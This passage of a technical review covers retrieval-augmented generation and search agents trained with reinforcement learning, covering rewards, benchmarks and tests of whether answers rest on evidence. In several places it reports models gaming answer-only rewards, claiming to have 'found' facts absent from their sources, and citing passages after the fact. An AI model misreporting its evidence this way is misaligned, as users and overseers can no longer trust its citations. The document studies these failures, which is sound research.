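### Training both parts on one reward

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (Song, Long and Chang, 2026) keeps the hard selection of documents. In its system, CoRAG, a reranker picks documents and a generator, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, writes the answer. Both learn from the same reward, which is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The reranker learns to rank documents higher if they have more often led to a reward, and the generator learns to make its better answers more likely. The two models share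 an objective, but not a probability model or a network.

The researchers trained CoRAG only on PopQA and tested it on five datasets. The table compares it with InstructRAG-FT, which trains the same generator separately on each dataset.

| Dataset and measure | InstructRAG-FT | CoRAG |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, correct | 66.2% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Natural Questions, correct | 65.7% | 72.4% |
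| 2WikiMultiHopQA, correct | 57.2% | 58.2% |
| ASQA, correct | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| ASQA, citation precision | 65.7% | 54.9% |
| ASQA, citation recall | 70.5% | 48.9% |

The gains on single-fact questions are substantial, and they carried over to datasets that CoRAG had not trained on. But on the first four datasets, an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, which is what the reward encouraged. Song and colleagues also report that training only the reranker or only the generator worked less well. They did not combine a separately trained reranker and generator, so their results do not contradict those of Lawton and colleagues.

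ASQA's questions are ambiguous and need longer answers drawn from several sources. Song and colleagues attribute the weaker ASQA results to this difference from PopQA, whose questions each need a single fact. The reward may also be a cause, since it ignores citations. The same Llama model with retrieved documents and no extra training got 40.0% of ASQA answers right, fewer than CoRAG, but its citation recall was much higher, at 66.4%. Training on answers alone may have improved the model's answers while making it worse at citing evidence for them.

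*Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) first trains a selector, then freezes it and trains the generator on whatever the selector returns, including its mistakes. This prepares the generator for the imperfect evidence it will get in use and avoids the difficulty of changing both parts at once. The generator is also rewarded for citations, but the reward depends only on how many sources it cites, so a citation can earn full credit without supporting the answer.

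## Models that search while they answer

The systems described so far search first and write afterwards. An engineer decides in advance how often the retriever runs and how many passages the generator gets, so if the search misses a fact, the generator cannot search for it. A *search agent* is a language model that decides, as it works, whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues define the difference by who makes these decisions, so a program that always searches three times is still a fixed pipeline.

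### One question, three searches

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give an example in which an agent must find the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born.

| Search | Query the model wrote | What the result added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curious fragrance information | Curious is a Britney Spears perfume |
| 2 | Britney Spears birthplace | Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi |
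| 3 | McComb, Mississippi location | McComb is a city in Pike County, Mississippi |

The model could not have written the second query without the first result, because the question does not name Spears. A version of the model trained to reason without searching guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

The third search added nothing the answer needed. Just before it, the model wrote that it needed to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi is. Jin and colleagues interpret the search as the model verifying its conclusion, but what the model wrote looks more like confusion.

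Since each query builds on the agent's earlier conclusions, an early mistake can misdirect later searches. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes a question asking for a state's bird. One clue was that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took this to mean that the state could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and made the other clues fit. After 38 searches, it answered "Himalayan monal". The correct answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho.

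### Learning from demonstrations

WebGPT (2021) was an early search agent. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser, first on demonstrations by people searching for answers and then on people's preferences between pairs of answers. WebGPT copied useful quotations as it browsed, then wrote its answer from them.

Self-RAG (2023) learned from training examples to write special markers in its text. Some markers trigger a search, and others record the model's grades for the retrieved passages or its own answer. Tang and colleagues treat Self-RAG as an early step towards search agents because it moved some control over retrieval from the pipeline to the model.

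Both systems needed examples of good behaviour, which are expensive to collect. *Reinforcement learning* needs only questions with known answers. The model tries different actions, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. Search-R1 and *ReSearch* (2025), developed at around the same time, both learned to search this way, without examples of the steps to take.

### How Search-R1 learns to search

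The prompt tells the model to reason, search whenever it lacks knowledge, and then give a short answer. When the model writes a query between two markers, the program pauses the model, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the text. The model then continues writing. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or has taken the maximum of four actions.

The reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The queries and the reasoning are not scored. The search engine stays fixed, and training does not need to pass an error signal through it, so Search-R1 avoids the problem that CLaRa solves with a straight-through estimator.

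Jin and colleagues tried two training algorithms. The simpler one, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If two of five attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.55. The right attempts get an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.1 and the wrong ones about −0.7. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The other algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of taking a group average.

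In simplified form, training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_t I_t\,A\,\log p(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the attempt. The full version also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The *mask* $I_t$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from a retrieved passage. In the Spears example, it is 1 for the three queries and 0 for the Wikipedia article on McComb. Without the mask, a successful attempt would also train the model to write that article, which has nothing to do with searching well. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, the average share of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

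### Gains over a single search

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested it on seven datasets. Every search used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three passages. The baseline was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which searched once and had no further training. They trained Search-R1 from both this version and the base version, which had not been tuned to follow instructions. The table shows exact matches, with Search-R1 trained using PPO.

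| Dataset | One search, untrained | Search-R1, instruction-tuned | Search-R1, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9% | 39.3% | 48.0% |
| TriviaQA | 58.5% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| PopQA | 39.2% | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 29.9% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (multi-hop) | 23.5% | 41.4% | 38.2% |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 5.8% | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| Bamboogle (multi-hop) | 20.8% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
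| Average | 30.4% | 38.5% | 43.1% |

The improvement from 30.4% to 43.1% combines the effects of repeated searching and training. Jin and colleagues did not test a model with the same training that searched only once. Training alone can have a large effect, as Lawton and colleagues found when they trained only the generator.

The instruction-tuned column gives better evidence about repeated search, because there Search-R1 starts from the same model as the baseline. Search-R1 gained 2.5 points on average on the first three datasets, where most questions need one fact, but 12.5 points on the four multi-hop datasets. The 3-billion-weight version lost half a point on the first three and gained ten on the others. Learning to write answers in the expected form should help with both kinds of question, so the larger multi-hop gain probably comes mostly from better reasoning and searching.

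### Rewarding a lucky guess

When asked whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II was older, Search-R1 found that Henry was born in 1949. It then searched twice for Hoyer, but the shortened passage that Jin and colleagues print has no birth date. The model wrote that it had "found out" that Hoyer was born on December 7, 1973, and correctly answered "John William Henry II". A correct answer earns the full reward whether the date came from a passage, from memory or from a guess. A random choice between the two men would earn it half the time.

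A reasonable answer can also go unrewarded. When asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the model found a passage describing it as self-titled and answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", the record's nickname, so the reward was zero.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports an experiment with 64 cases that required looking up evidence. The answers were correct in 54 cases, but only 43 of those were supported by evidence, and the other 11 were right by accident. A reward based only on correctness would treat both groups the same. On standard tests, models can also answer correctly from memory, without retrieving evidence. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model without retrieval matched the reference answer for 36.65% of 3,869 test questions.

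Training an agent with a reward for only the answer can make it less thorough. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on sample searches, then applied reinforcement learning with this reward. The agent came to rely on the last few clues in a question without checking the others, and it cited fewer pages than before.

### Rewarding citations and evidence

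Zhang and colleagues added a reward for citations. For each training question, a language model writes a list of statements that a full solution should establish. A judge model counts a statement only if the answer names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and it connects to the final answer through other supported statements. The reward is

$$R=0.7\,c+0.3\,c\,s$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the share of statements established, divided by the highest share among the attempts at that question. A correct answer without support earns 0.7, and the best-supported correct answer earns 1.

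The agents were tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. The score depends on how much text an agent can accumulate before it must stop. The citation figures come from a subset of the questions.

| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported, of 10.1 | Score, 64,000 tokens | Score, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample searches only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 12.2 | 20.5 |
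| Plus answer reward | 3.5 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Plus answer and citation rewards | 4.3 | 6.6 | 17.9 | 24.8 |

Reinforcement learning was done with a 64,000-token limit. Rewarding correct answers alone improved the score at that limit but not at 128,000 tokens, where the score dropped slightly, possibly by chance. Adding the citation reward raised the 128,000-token score by almost six points over the answer reward alone, and by five to seven points on three other tests. These results suggest that rewarding an agent for supporting its answers also helps it find correct ones, perhaps because it keeps checking clues.

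Giving the citation reward to wrong answers as well instead lowered the BrowseComp score of a smaller model, with 4 billion weights, from 17.5 to 13.3. The model had scored 14.1 before reinforcement learning. When few attempts in a group are correct, a wrong but well-cited attempt can receive more than the group's average reward, and the model then learns to repeat it.

An attempt that ends in a wrong answer can still contain useful searches. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. One search found that Naratheinkha was the king and that Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. If an attempt with these two facts fails, a reward based only on the final answer gives it zero, the same as an attempt that found nothing.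 Huang and colleagues instead reward each search query for the new evidence it finds, even if the final answer is wrong.

They trained Qwen3-4B on 14,000 questions with known supporting passages. Compared with the answer reward alone, this method raised average word overlap with the reference answers from 51.3 to 54.3 across seven datasets, and by 4.8 points on multi-hop questions. Adding the evidence reward to the whole attempt still raised the average to 52.6, so rewarding evidence in wrong attempts does not always do harm. Zhang and colleagues used harder questions, on which correct attempts may have been too rare to offset the well-cited wrong ones.

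The gain seems to come from finding more evidence rather than using it better. On 1,200 separate questions, the agent trained with the evidence reward found every needed passage for 167, compared with 142 for the agent trained only on answers. When the two agents found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good. The earlier *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found only limited gains from rewarding retrieval.

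Rewarding an agent for finding evidence also requires rules that stop it from collecting the reward too easily. *EG-GRPO* (2026) credits each fact only the first time it appears, so an agent cannot earn more by finding it again. *SEEDS* (2026) penalises opening irrelevant documents. On multi-hop questions, it also rewards the agent for documents that link two facts without containing the answer, such as the page connecting Curious with Spears.

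### When another search helps

For many questions, a few searches are enough. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites a study in which an agent's accuracy rose over about the first three searches and then levelled off. The most consistent gain in that study came from improving each search by combining word and embedding search and then reranking the results. The paper also cites a study in which forcing a model to search again raised the cost without improving accuracy.

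Harder questions take longer to answer. Liu and Zhu tested six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, annotators had marked the documents that contain enough information to work out the answer. All six agents used the same retriever.

| Agent | Correct | Marked documents found | Median searches |
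|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

The most accurate agent searched least and the least accurate searched most, but this doesn't show that searching less improves answers, because an agent can stop once it has found the answer. Accuracy depended mainly on finding the right documents. On the 366 questions where some agents found a marked document and others didn't, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

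The agents usually found useful evidence early. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of search steps added no new evidence. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86–92% of each agent's accuracy. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that an agent stopped early would still give the answer it reached later. The limit would also save little on a typical question, since the median number of searches was already between 14 and 33.

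A single search can compete with repeated searches when the question contains the words or ideas needed to find the evidence, but usually not when the second query depends on the first result. This fits the results for Search-R1, whose instruction-tuned version gained a little on single-fact questions and much more on multi-hop ones. Tang and colleagues note that a fixed workflow may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions.

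### What repeated search costs

The cost of ordinary retrieval depends mainly on the size of the collection, whereas an agent's cost also grows with the number of steps and tokens it uses, as *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) points out. In Liu and Zhu's tests, each search returned five excerpts of up to 512 tokens, or 2,560 tokens in total. After every search, the model continues from all the results so far. Over 30 searches, the model would therefore process up to

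$$2{,}560\times(1+2+\dots+30)\approx 1.19\text{ million tokens}$$

of search results, even though the results themselves total only 76,800 tokens. Running two searches at a time halves the number of steps and reduces the total to about 614,000. Systems can also store and reuse part of the computation, so the actual saving may be smaller. GLM 5.1 averaged 1.87 queries per step and finished in 10.6 search steps, compared with 31.8 for gpt-oss-120b, which ran one query at a time.

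Whether extra searching is worthwhile depends on how much a better answer is worth. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) penalizes extra searching by multiplying an answer's quality score by $e^{-0.05(R-1)}$, where $R$ is the number of search rounds. Each extra round must therefore improve quality by about 5% to offset the penalty. The 0.05 rate is a choice, and a user who needs a quick reply might set it much higher.

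### Condensing evidence for a long report

The accumulated text can also exceed the model's input limit. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly for this reason. Excerpts from search results made up 66–85% of the text available to the agents, while the full documents they opened made up 2–16%.

A *research-report agent* may investigate many aspects of a topic before writing several pages, so it has to condense what it finds. It can save quotations, as WebGPT did, or write notes and discard the sources. Liu and Zhu suggest removing duplicate results and dropping old excerpts once the agent has used their content. Each method can lose information. A quotation may lack the sentence that identifies "he", a note may omit a qualification, and the agent may discard a fact before discovering that it matters. When the agent writes from its notes, it works much like a data-to-text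 system, and its report can match the notes perfectly but still be wrong because of what they left out.

Experiments on related tasks give some idea of the loss. In *AWM* (2026), an agent took notes while working through long documents, and the notes alone were enough to answer only 151 of 500 questions. A better method of keeping notes raised this to 224. It made 107 questions answerable that had not been before, but lost information needed for 34 that were answerable from the original notes. The share of correct final answers rose from 36.2% to 44.4%.

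In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a small language model answered 73.7% of questions correctly with the full context. When it could keep only five facts, its accuracy fell to 36.3%, mainly because the needed fact was missing from its memory for more than half the questions. Neither experiment involved writing reports. A stronger model that could keep more facts would probably lose less accuracy.

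### How much reports cover

A research report has no single reference answer, so graders usually check it against a list of points. ResearchRubrics, for example, has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria written by experts, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). In September 2026, *Dr.Credit* (2026) reported a score of 58.0 for Kimi K3 with search tools. It also listed 61.5 for Google's Gemini Deep Research and 59.7 for OpenAI's Deep Research, but it took those two scores from the benchmark's paper, so they may be for older versions.

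Huang, Yan and colleagues published a larger test in *DRBench Pro* (October 2026). They started from 48 Wikipedia articles and followed links up to three steps away. Each link became a point that a report might cover, such as how one person or event relates to another. The test has 144 research requests with about 306 points each. The agents see only the request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks which points their reports cover.

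*Breadth* measures coverage of a topic's main directions, and *depth* measures how far a report follows chains of related facts. Each report's overall score is $\sqrt{\text{breadth}\times\text{depth}}$, and these scores are then averaged. The table shows six of the 16 results.

| Agent | Overall | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% |
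| o3 Deep Research | 49.5% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia | 47.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, with its own web search | 36.5% | 31.1% | 44.1% |

The two results for Qwen3.8 Max differ by 11 points, more than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. How an agent searches can therefore matter as much as which model it uses. Part of the difference may come from the test, because it takes its points from Wikipedia and one version of the agent searched only there.

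The scores measure only how well a report covers a list of points, many of which are details that a good report could reasonably omit. A score of 57% therefore does not mean that 43% of the report was wrong, or that it left out 43% of what a reader needed. An agent also loses nothing for adding false claims to an otherwise thorough report. The choice of points affects the scores too. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the original requests and points. When Kimi K2.6 built a new version for ten cases, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 56.8% to 40.2% and Grok 4.5's from 51.3% to 37.6%, so Claude still led, but by less. Even so, the scores largely agreed with experts' rankings of overall quality on 72 reports, with a correlation of 0.83.

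## Whether the answer rests on the evidence

A research report can cover every point on a grader's list and cite a page for each, even if the model wrote it all from memory and matched pages to it afterwards. Two kinds of test can reveal this. In a causal test, an engineer removes or alters the evidence and reruns the system to see whether the answer changes. In a logical test, a grader checks whether each cited source supports its claim.

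The two tests can give different results. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris" from memory and cite a page that confirms it. The page supports the answer but did not affect it. A model may also take a figure from one page and cite another that does not support it, even though evidence determined the answer.

### Correct or not, supported or not

An answer can pass both tests and still be false. The table shows four possible answers, with made-up citations, to the question of which club the footballer Anthony Gordon plays for. He moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona in 2026, one of the changes that Walters and colleagues used in their experiments.

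| | The cited page supports the answer | The cited page does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Barcelona", citing his current Wikipedia page | "Barcelona", citing a page about the club's stadium |
| Wrong | "Newcastle United", citing a player profile from 2025 | "Newcastle United", citing his current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona |

A grader will accept the outdated profile if they only compare answers with citations, and the page about the stadium if they only know the true answer.

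Oumi, a company that builds custom AI models, counted some of these cases for the New York Times. It tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, on difficult factual questions with known answers. Of 1,609 overviews from early 2026, 630 (39%) gave the correct answer and had support for every claim. Another 842 (52%) gave the correct answer but made at least one unsupported claim. The other 137 were wrong, and Oumi's count does not show how many of those had full support. Many of the 842 may have had good support for the answer itself, because one unsupported side remark was enough to put an overview in that group.

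Correctness and support can also move in opposite directions. When Google switched the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of answers that were correct rose, but The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that lacked full support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

### A leading system that ignored its passages

The best-known causal test is in Krishna, Roy and Iyyer's *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021). They built a system for ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-long answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with questions such as how jellyfish function without brains. A retriever found seven Wikipedia passages for each question, and a generator with 486 million weights wrote an answer from them. The system led the public ranking for the task in April 2021.

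The researchers then gave the trained generator random Wikipedia passages instead. The table shows the effect on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. The scores are for the validation questions, which developers use to check a system while building it.

| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| The system's answers, with retrieved passages | 24.4 |
| The system's answers, with random passages | 24.2 |
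| The longest human-written answer to each question | 21.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| A random answer from the training data | 16.2 |
| Answers from RAG, the system of Lewis and colleagues | 16.1 |

Readers also saw little difference. In 193 comparisons, they preferred the answer from retrieved passages 40% of the time and the answer from random passages 33% of the time, with no preference in the rest. When the generator could choose its words more freely, readers slightly preferred the answers from random passages, by 37% to 31%.

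The generator had probably learned much of what it needed in training. Krishna and colleagues had people compare 300 validation questions with the most similar training questions. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data, and all had a training question on a similar topic. The human-written answers also shared few words with the retrieved passages, so training did little to make the generator use those passages.

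ROUGE-L made these problems hard to see. Copying the question five times answers nothing, but it repeats names that occur in the reference answers, and longer texts tend to score higher. The system also scored above the human-written answers, although readers preferred the human ones by 68% to 14%. The ranking combined ROUGE-L with a check that the retriever had found the right page, so a team could have done well even if its generator didn't use the retrieved pages.

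Because ROUGE-L is so unreliable, it could also have missed a real benefit from retrieval. The readers' choices are better evidence, but most of the readers were computer science students who found it hard to judge answers on unfamiliar subjects, so they may have overlooked differences in accuracy. Even so, if the retrieved passages had mattered much, replacing them with random ones should have hurt the system's results more than it did.

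### Removing, replacing and falsifying evidence

Krishna and colleagues recommended random passages as a standard control. Newer experiments change one piece of evidence at a time. *CUE-R* (2026) removes a passage, duplicates it, or replaces it with one that does not support the answer. It then measures both the answer's correctness and its support. Measuring support matters because the answer can stay the same while its support gets worse.

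An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the passage, since another passage may contain the same fact. Replacing the fact with a false one gives clearer evidence. If an engineer changes Swift's birthplace in a passage to Leicester and the answer changes to "Leicester", the model almost certainly took the answer from the passage. *Accept or Repair* (2026) uses two public tests of this kind. NQ-Swap takes a passage that answers a real question and replaces the answer with another name of the same type. FaithEval includes multiple-choice questions with passages that support a false answer.

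Testing a search agent requires a longer experiment because a document can affect later searches. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that an agent saw at one step, keeps everything before that step the same, and lets the agent continue. In the question about the perfume Curious, for example, deleting the page that names Britney Spears could keep the agent from searching for her birthplace.

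*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) repeated the off-topic control and got the opposite result from the ELI5 experiment. When given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. Without any passages, it answered 83.7% correctly. The prompts also differed, because the model was instructed to use only the passages when it had them.

The same instruction made ordinary retrieval harmful in that test. Accuracy was about six points lower with properly retrieved passages than with none, because the model relied entirely on the passages and did not answer from memory when the retriever missed the fact. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

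### When the evidence contradicts memory

Kochelka and colleagues found that models restate false triples almost as faithfully as true ones. When models answer questions, how closely they follow the text they are given varies far more. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time.

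*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) and Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, both attribute the gap to the wording of the passages. Longpre and colleagues changed only the name in a real passage, so the rest of the text still fitted the original answer. For example, a biography of Swift with the name changed to "Defoe" still describes a clergyman from Dublin. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout. This explanation is plausible, but the studies were also three years apart and used different models, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

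Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions about subjects such as films and books. In one condition, each model saw a single false sentence before the question. In another, it answered first and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed.

| Model | Adopted the false answer when it saw the sentence first | Adopted it after giving its own answer |
|---|---|---|
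| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% |

Models kept their own answers more often when the fact was well known. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the document's false answer for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of the most popular. Instructions had a larger effect. When told to answer only from the document, models followed it almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. These figures don't show whether the models detected the conflict. A system with ten retrieved passages might also behave differently, since some passages could contradict the false one.

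The kind of fact also affects whether a model follows the evidence. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that evidence is least likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed, and that this predicts resistance better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect from how often editors had revised a subject's database entry, but most of those facts were stable, such as a film's director. If changing facts really are the hardest to correct, evidence is least effective where a model's stored knowledge is most likely to be outdated.

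Sometimes a model appears to resist the evidence because it has not read the page. Walters and colleagues asked models to check 50 outdated sports claims, first with a page of search results to explore and then with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt.

| Model | Accepted the outdated claim, had to find the page | Accepted it, page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
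| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

In all 14 of its failures, gemma-4-31b relied on the short excerpts in the search results without opening a page. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, answered more than half of all prompts from excerpts alone. Across the seven model configurations that received identical search results, 6.4% of answers from excerpts alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

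Qwen3-8b still failed on eight claims even when given the page. To study failures like these, the researchers estimated which club the model favoured at each layer. In failed cases, it favoured the new club at first but switched to the old one in the final layers. The page had therefore affected the model's internal state without changing its answer, an effect that checking only the answers would miss. However, the prompt also contained a line naming the old club, so the model's memory was not the only thing favouring that answer.

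### When following the evidence is the wrong response

Swap tests usually count an answer as a success if it follows the altered passage. This is a reasonable way to measure how much the passage controls the answer, and when the passage is a contract or a corrected record, users want the answer to follow it. But a user who asks a medical question wants true information, even if the retrieved page is wrong.

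*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models falsified medical evidence in which another term, in one case "toaster", replaced the name of the real treatment. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish medical treatments from other things using the internal state of Qwen-2.5-7B. After about six mentions in the false evidence, the classifier consistently placed "toaster" among the treatments. This shows that text given to a model can displace even basic knowledge, but it is a case study of one word in a small model and does not show that the model would recommend a toaster to a patient.

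Either the page or the system's memory can be wrong, so the choice between them has to depend on why they differ. A newer date is a good reason to prefer the page about Gordon, but a page that calls a toaster a treatment is wrong whatever its date. If the system cannot determine which source is right, it can report the disagreement instead of giving only one answer.

### Citation precision and recall

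The logical test needs a definition of support. In 2023, Rashkin and colleagues proposed a standard called *attributable to identified sources*. A statement meets it if a reader who understands the statement in context would agree that "According to this source, [statement]". The answer "Newcastle United" meets this standard if it cites the outdated profile of Gordon.

Gao and colleagues turned this idea into two scores in ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that the cited passages, read together, fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to such support. A citation contributes if its sentence is fully supported and the cited passage either supports the sentence on its own or is needed because the other cited passages don't fully support it.

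Here is an answer of three sentences with four passages, A to D.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author of Gulliver's Travels was born in Dublin. | A names Swift as the author; B gives his birthplace | yes | 2 of 2 |
| The book appeared in 1726. | C gives the date; D describes the 1996 miniseries | yes | 1 of 2 |
| Benjamin Motte published it. | D | no | 0 of 1 |

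$$\text{recall}=\frac{2}{3}\approx 67\%,\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{2+1+0}{2+2+1}=60\%$$

Both scores are well below 100%, although all three sentences are true. An answer that kept only the citation of C would have 100% precision but 33% recall, so neither score is enough alone.

Some researchers define "citation precision" differently. In a 2026 contest on scientific questions, it meant the share of cited documents that annotators had marked as relevant. Michaels and Johnson (2026, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*) entered answers from two frontier models that had each read ten documents per question. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to compare every claim with the documents.

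| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited documents that annotators marked as relevant | 90% | 100% |
| Claims supported by the cited documents | 42% | 53% |
| Claims supported by any of the ten documents | 56% | 55% |

The models chose good documents, but the judge found no support in the cited document for about half the claims. Citing the wrong one of the ten documents accounts for 14 percentage points of these unsupported claims for GPT-5.5 and almost none for Claude. The judge found no support for the rest in any of the ten documents.

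Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models wrote mostly from memory, but their logical test cannot establish that. The prompt asked for a synthesis, and the judge may have rejected conclusions that the models drew from the documents. The test also used only 47 questions and one judge. Running the models again with the documents removed or altered would give better evidence of where the claims came from.

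### Citations attached after the fact

Some systems write an answer first and then search for a source to cite, so the source may support the answer but cannot have produced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that even a model given the passages from the start can do something similar, answering from memory and then citing a passage with matching words. They call this *post-rationalisation*. They also use "faithful" more strictly than usual, for a citation whose document both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

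Their example is "The capital of Germany is Berlin". One passage states this, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that learned the answer in training might cite the nightlife passage because it contains the word "Berlin", and a grader would catch the error. If the model cites the first passage, the grader can't tell from the citation whether the answer came from that passage or from training.

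To test for such matching, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights built for answering with citations. They added each phrase to a passage that the model had not cited for it and ran the model again. The model then cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had earlier marked that passage as relevant, and in 12% when the passage came from a random document. The 57% counts only runs in which the new answer repeated the phrase, and it comes from one model.

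In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a control. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article on Ledger was still available.

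The control is the same run without the added words. The effect of the added words is then

$$P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{words added})-P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{no words added})$$

The subtraction can reverse the result. In one version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan added words to passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. This reduced the share of answers in which the model cited the passage anywhere from 100% to between 79% and 90%. Without the subtraction, those rates would look like strong evidence of matching.

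In the main version, the researchers altered only retrieved passages that the model had not cited for the claim, so the control rate was zero. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and three search agents that others had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The figures measure how often a claim's citation moved to the altered passage.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
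| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not noticeably improve the citations. The only statistically clear change was a decline for R-Search on RAGTruth. This is consistent with the rewards, which did not depend on whether citations were right. The experiment could probably have detected a change of about seven points, but not a smaller one. All the models received the same five passages and could not search, so the agents might cite differently when they choose their own evidence.

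A citation that moves this easily is poor evidence of where the answer came from, but its movement does not prove that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken the information about Ledger from the right article and then cited the wrong passage. Some of the altered passages may also have supported the claim once they contained its words, which would make citing them defensible. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this happened.

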